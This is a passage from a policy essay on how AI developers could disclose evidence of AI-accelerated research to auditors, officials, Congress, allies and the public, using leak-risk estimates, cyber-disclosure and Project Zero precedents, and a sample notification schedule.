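Without advisers, the members of the Gang of Eight could be as unable to judge what they heard as Senator Rockefeller was in 2003. But if each member brought four, 40 people would know and the chance of a leak would rise to 33%.

A longer wait also gives people more time to leak. If each person's 1% chance of leaking applies every month, the chance that at least one of eight people leaks within four months is more than one in four. Adding stages to protect a secret can therefore make it more likely to leak.

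This model is illustrative too, and the 1% is invented. If 500 employees knew a company's training methods, a leak would be almost certain at that rate, yet companies often keep such methods private. People also influence one another. An employee who sees a colleague punished for speaking may stay quiet, or may become angry enough to talk. Spies choose their targets, so one careless official with a poorly protected laptop could be a greater risk than 50 careful ones.

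The model also counts every leak as equally bad. Suppose 100 people know that research has tripled in speed, but only eight officials know how the company did it. On the same assumptions, there is a 63% chance that the speed figure leaks and an 8% chance that the method does. If the company plans to publish the figure within a month anyway, an early leak of it does little damage. This is a strong argument for sharing basic facts widely and limiting the details to a few people.

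### Keeping secrecy temporary

American rules on cyberattacks offer a model for limiting secrecy. A publicly traded company must tell investors about a serious attack, but the attorney general can delay the announcement by up to 30 days, then by another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances by a final 60. Any longer delay needs an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator.

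The Department of Justice (2023) considers whether announcing the attack would be dangerous, not whether the attack itself was. It can also delay only part of an announcement, so a company might have to say when an attack happened but be allowed to withhold how. Each extension requires a new finding that disclosure is still dangerous. According to the law firm Hunton, if the attorney general refuses an extension or does not reply, the company must disclose the attack within four business days of the current delay ending.

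These rules would need to change to suit an acceleration. The full 120 days is too long, as the delay calculation shows. The attorney general also serves the president, who may want the secret kept. Because the deadlines depend on when a company decides an attack is serious, executives can gain time by delaying that decision. A better trigger would be a threshold published in advance, such as AI leading half of a company's research.

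Software security researchers use shorter deadlines when the danger is more urgent. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* normally gives a software company 90 days to repair a flaw. If the company misses the deadline, Google's researchers publish the details. When attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets seven days.

Project Zero also tells the public that it has reported a vulnerability, without giving the technical details. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team says within about a week who received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires.

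A notice about AI might say that a company's research had passed a published threshold, that the company had told the White House, the government's testing centre and two congressional committees, and that a summary would follow by a certain date. Journalists and voters would know what to ask about. The notice might also cause alarm, because people would have to guess at the details for a few weeks. Few people have had to interpret a notice about the speed of AI research, unlike the software flaws that Project Zero reports, which the public is used to.

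Deadlines help only if someone can enforce them, so no single office should hold the only copy of a warning, and at least one recipient should be outside the executive. That recipient could be a congressional committee, perhaps the joint select committee that the Center for American Progress proposes, or an outside auditor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the Super Intelligence Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, each will soon have an auditor who could hold a copy. But the company pays its auditor, so the contract must let the auditor publish an agreed statement even if the company changes its mind.

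The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the House, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be in a good position to notice an acceleration, but they would still be part of the executive branch. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect, enough time for four and a half years of progress if AI were developing at three times the old pace.

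### A sample schedule

The schedule below is for an American developer whose research passes a published threshold on day 0. The last column gives the deadline for each recipient, or the company itself, to publish a summary.

| Audience | Day told | Content withheld | Duty in return | Latest date for a public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | 0 | Model weights | Check the figures and hold a dated copy of the company's public statement | Day 30, saying whether the company's summary is fair |
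| White House and CAISSI | 1 | Model weights, and any methods not needed to check the claim | Name a responsible official and begin testing | Day 60, from CAISSI |
| Congressional commerce and intelligence committees | 1 | Training methods | Include technical staff and question the executive within two weeks | Day 60 |
| UK AISI and other allied testing bodies | 1 | Training methods | Look for the same trend in their own tests | Day 60 |
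| Other leading developers | 7 | Training methods, research plans and release dates | Check their own data and report similar signs to their governments | Day 60 |
| Public | 7 for a notice, 30 for a summary | Training methods and security weaknesses | None | Day 30, from the company |

If AI development runs at three times its old pace, the public would get its notice after as much progress as used to take 21 days, and the summary after as much as used to take 90. Officials have the first week to ask questions and prepare a response before reporters call. Other developers get little more than the public does, partly because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to exchange plans.

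The company could delay part of its summary once, by up to 30 days, if publishing that part would be dangerous. The White House could ask for the delay, but the leaders of both parties on one of the committees would have to agree. If they did not reply, the company would publish.

Most of these duties would be voluntary today. A company can refuse to show a competitor more evidence until the competitor checks its own data, but it has no such power over a president or a committee chair. The schedule also depends on the company measuring its research honestly, which an outside auditor can only partly guarantee.

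### Three difficult cases

**If someone has probably stolen the model weights,** the company should follow a faster schedule, because the thief could use the model to automate research without having to invent the methods that produced it. The company should tell the FBI and the NSA within hours, and allied cybersecurity agencies by the next day, because the thief may be running the model in their countries. It should tell competitors soon afterwards, since the same intruder may target them next. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

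The public should still get its notice by day 7. Hospitals and banks may soon face attacks using the stolen model, and keeping the model's existence secret would not protect them from a thief who already has it. But the company could delay explaining how the thief got in until it had closed the gap. The Department of Justice accepts a similar reason for delay when an announcement would undermine repairs to critical systems. The growth figure has nothing to do with the repair, so the company should publish it on time.

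**The executive tries to suppress the warning.** Suppose the White House classifies CAISSI's assessment on day 10 and asks the company to publish nothing. Two congressional committees, the auditor and the British testers already have the company's own figures, which American officials normally cannot classify. The public has also seen a notice that a summary is due on day 30. If the company gives in, the auditor publishes the agreed statement.

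Officials could also put pressure on the auditor, especially if it also works for the government. A court might temporarily block publication, as one did in the *Progressive* case. Employees would then be an important last resort. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protections for people who report dangers to public safety or national security, but IFP still lists it as not yet passed. Even if the warning comes out, the schedule cannot make a president act on it.

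**The evidence is ambiguous.** A company might find that its models are improving faster but be unable to tell whether AI is responsible or whether the change will last. If it raises the alarm and turns out to be wrong, officials may ignore its next warning. If it waits for another three months of data, the amount of progress made in the meantime depends on the size of the speed-up, which it does not know. Lorica reported a speed-up factor between 1.1 and 2.9 for Anthropic. In that range, a 90-day wait would see as much progress as 99 to 261 days at the old pace.

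The company should still send the data to its auditor and the testing bodies on the usual dates. They can compare it with evidence from other companies, which no developer can easily do alone. The White House needs only a short note saying that the testing centre is examining a possible acceleration. In its day 30 summary, the company should give the full range of estimates and say what result would narrow that range.

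Ambiguous results would be easier to handle if companies published the same measures every 90 days. A small rise would then be one more point on a familiar chart, and a company would not have to choose between raising an alarm and saying nothing.
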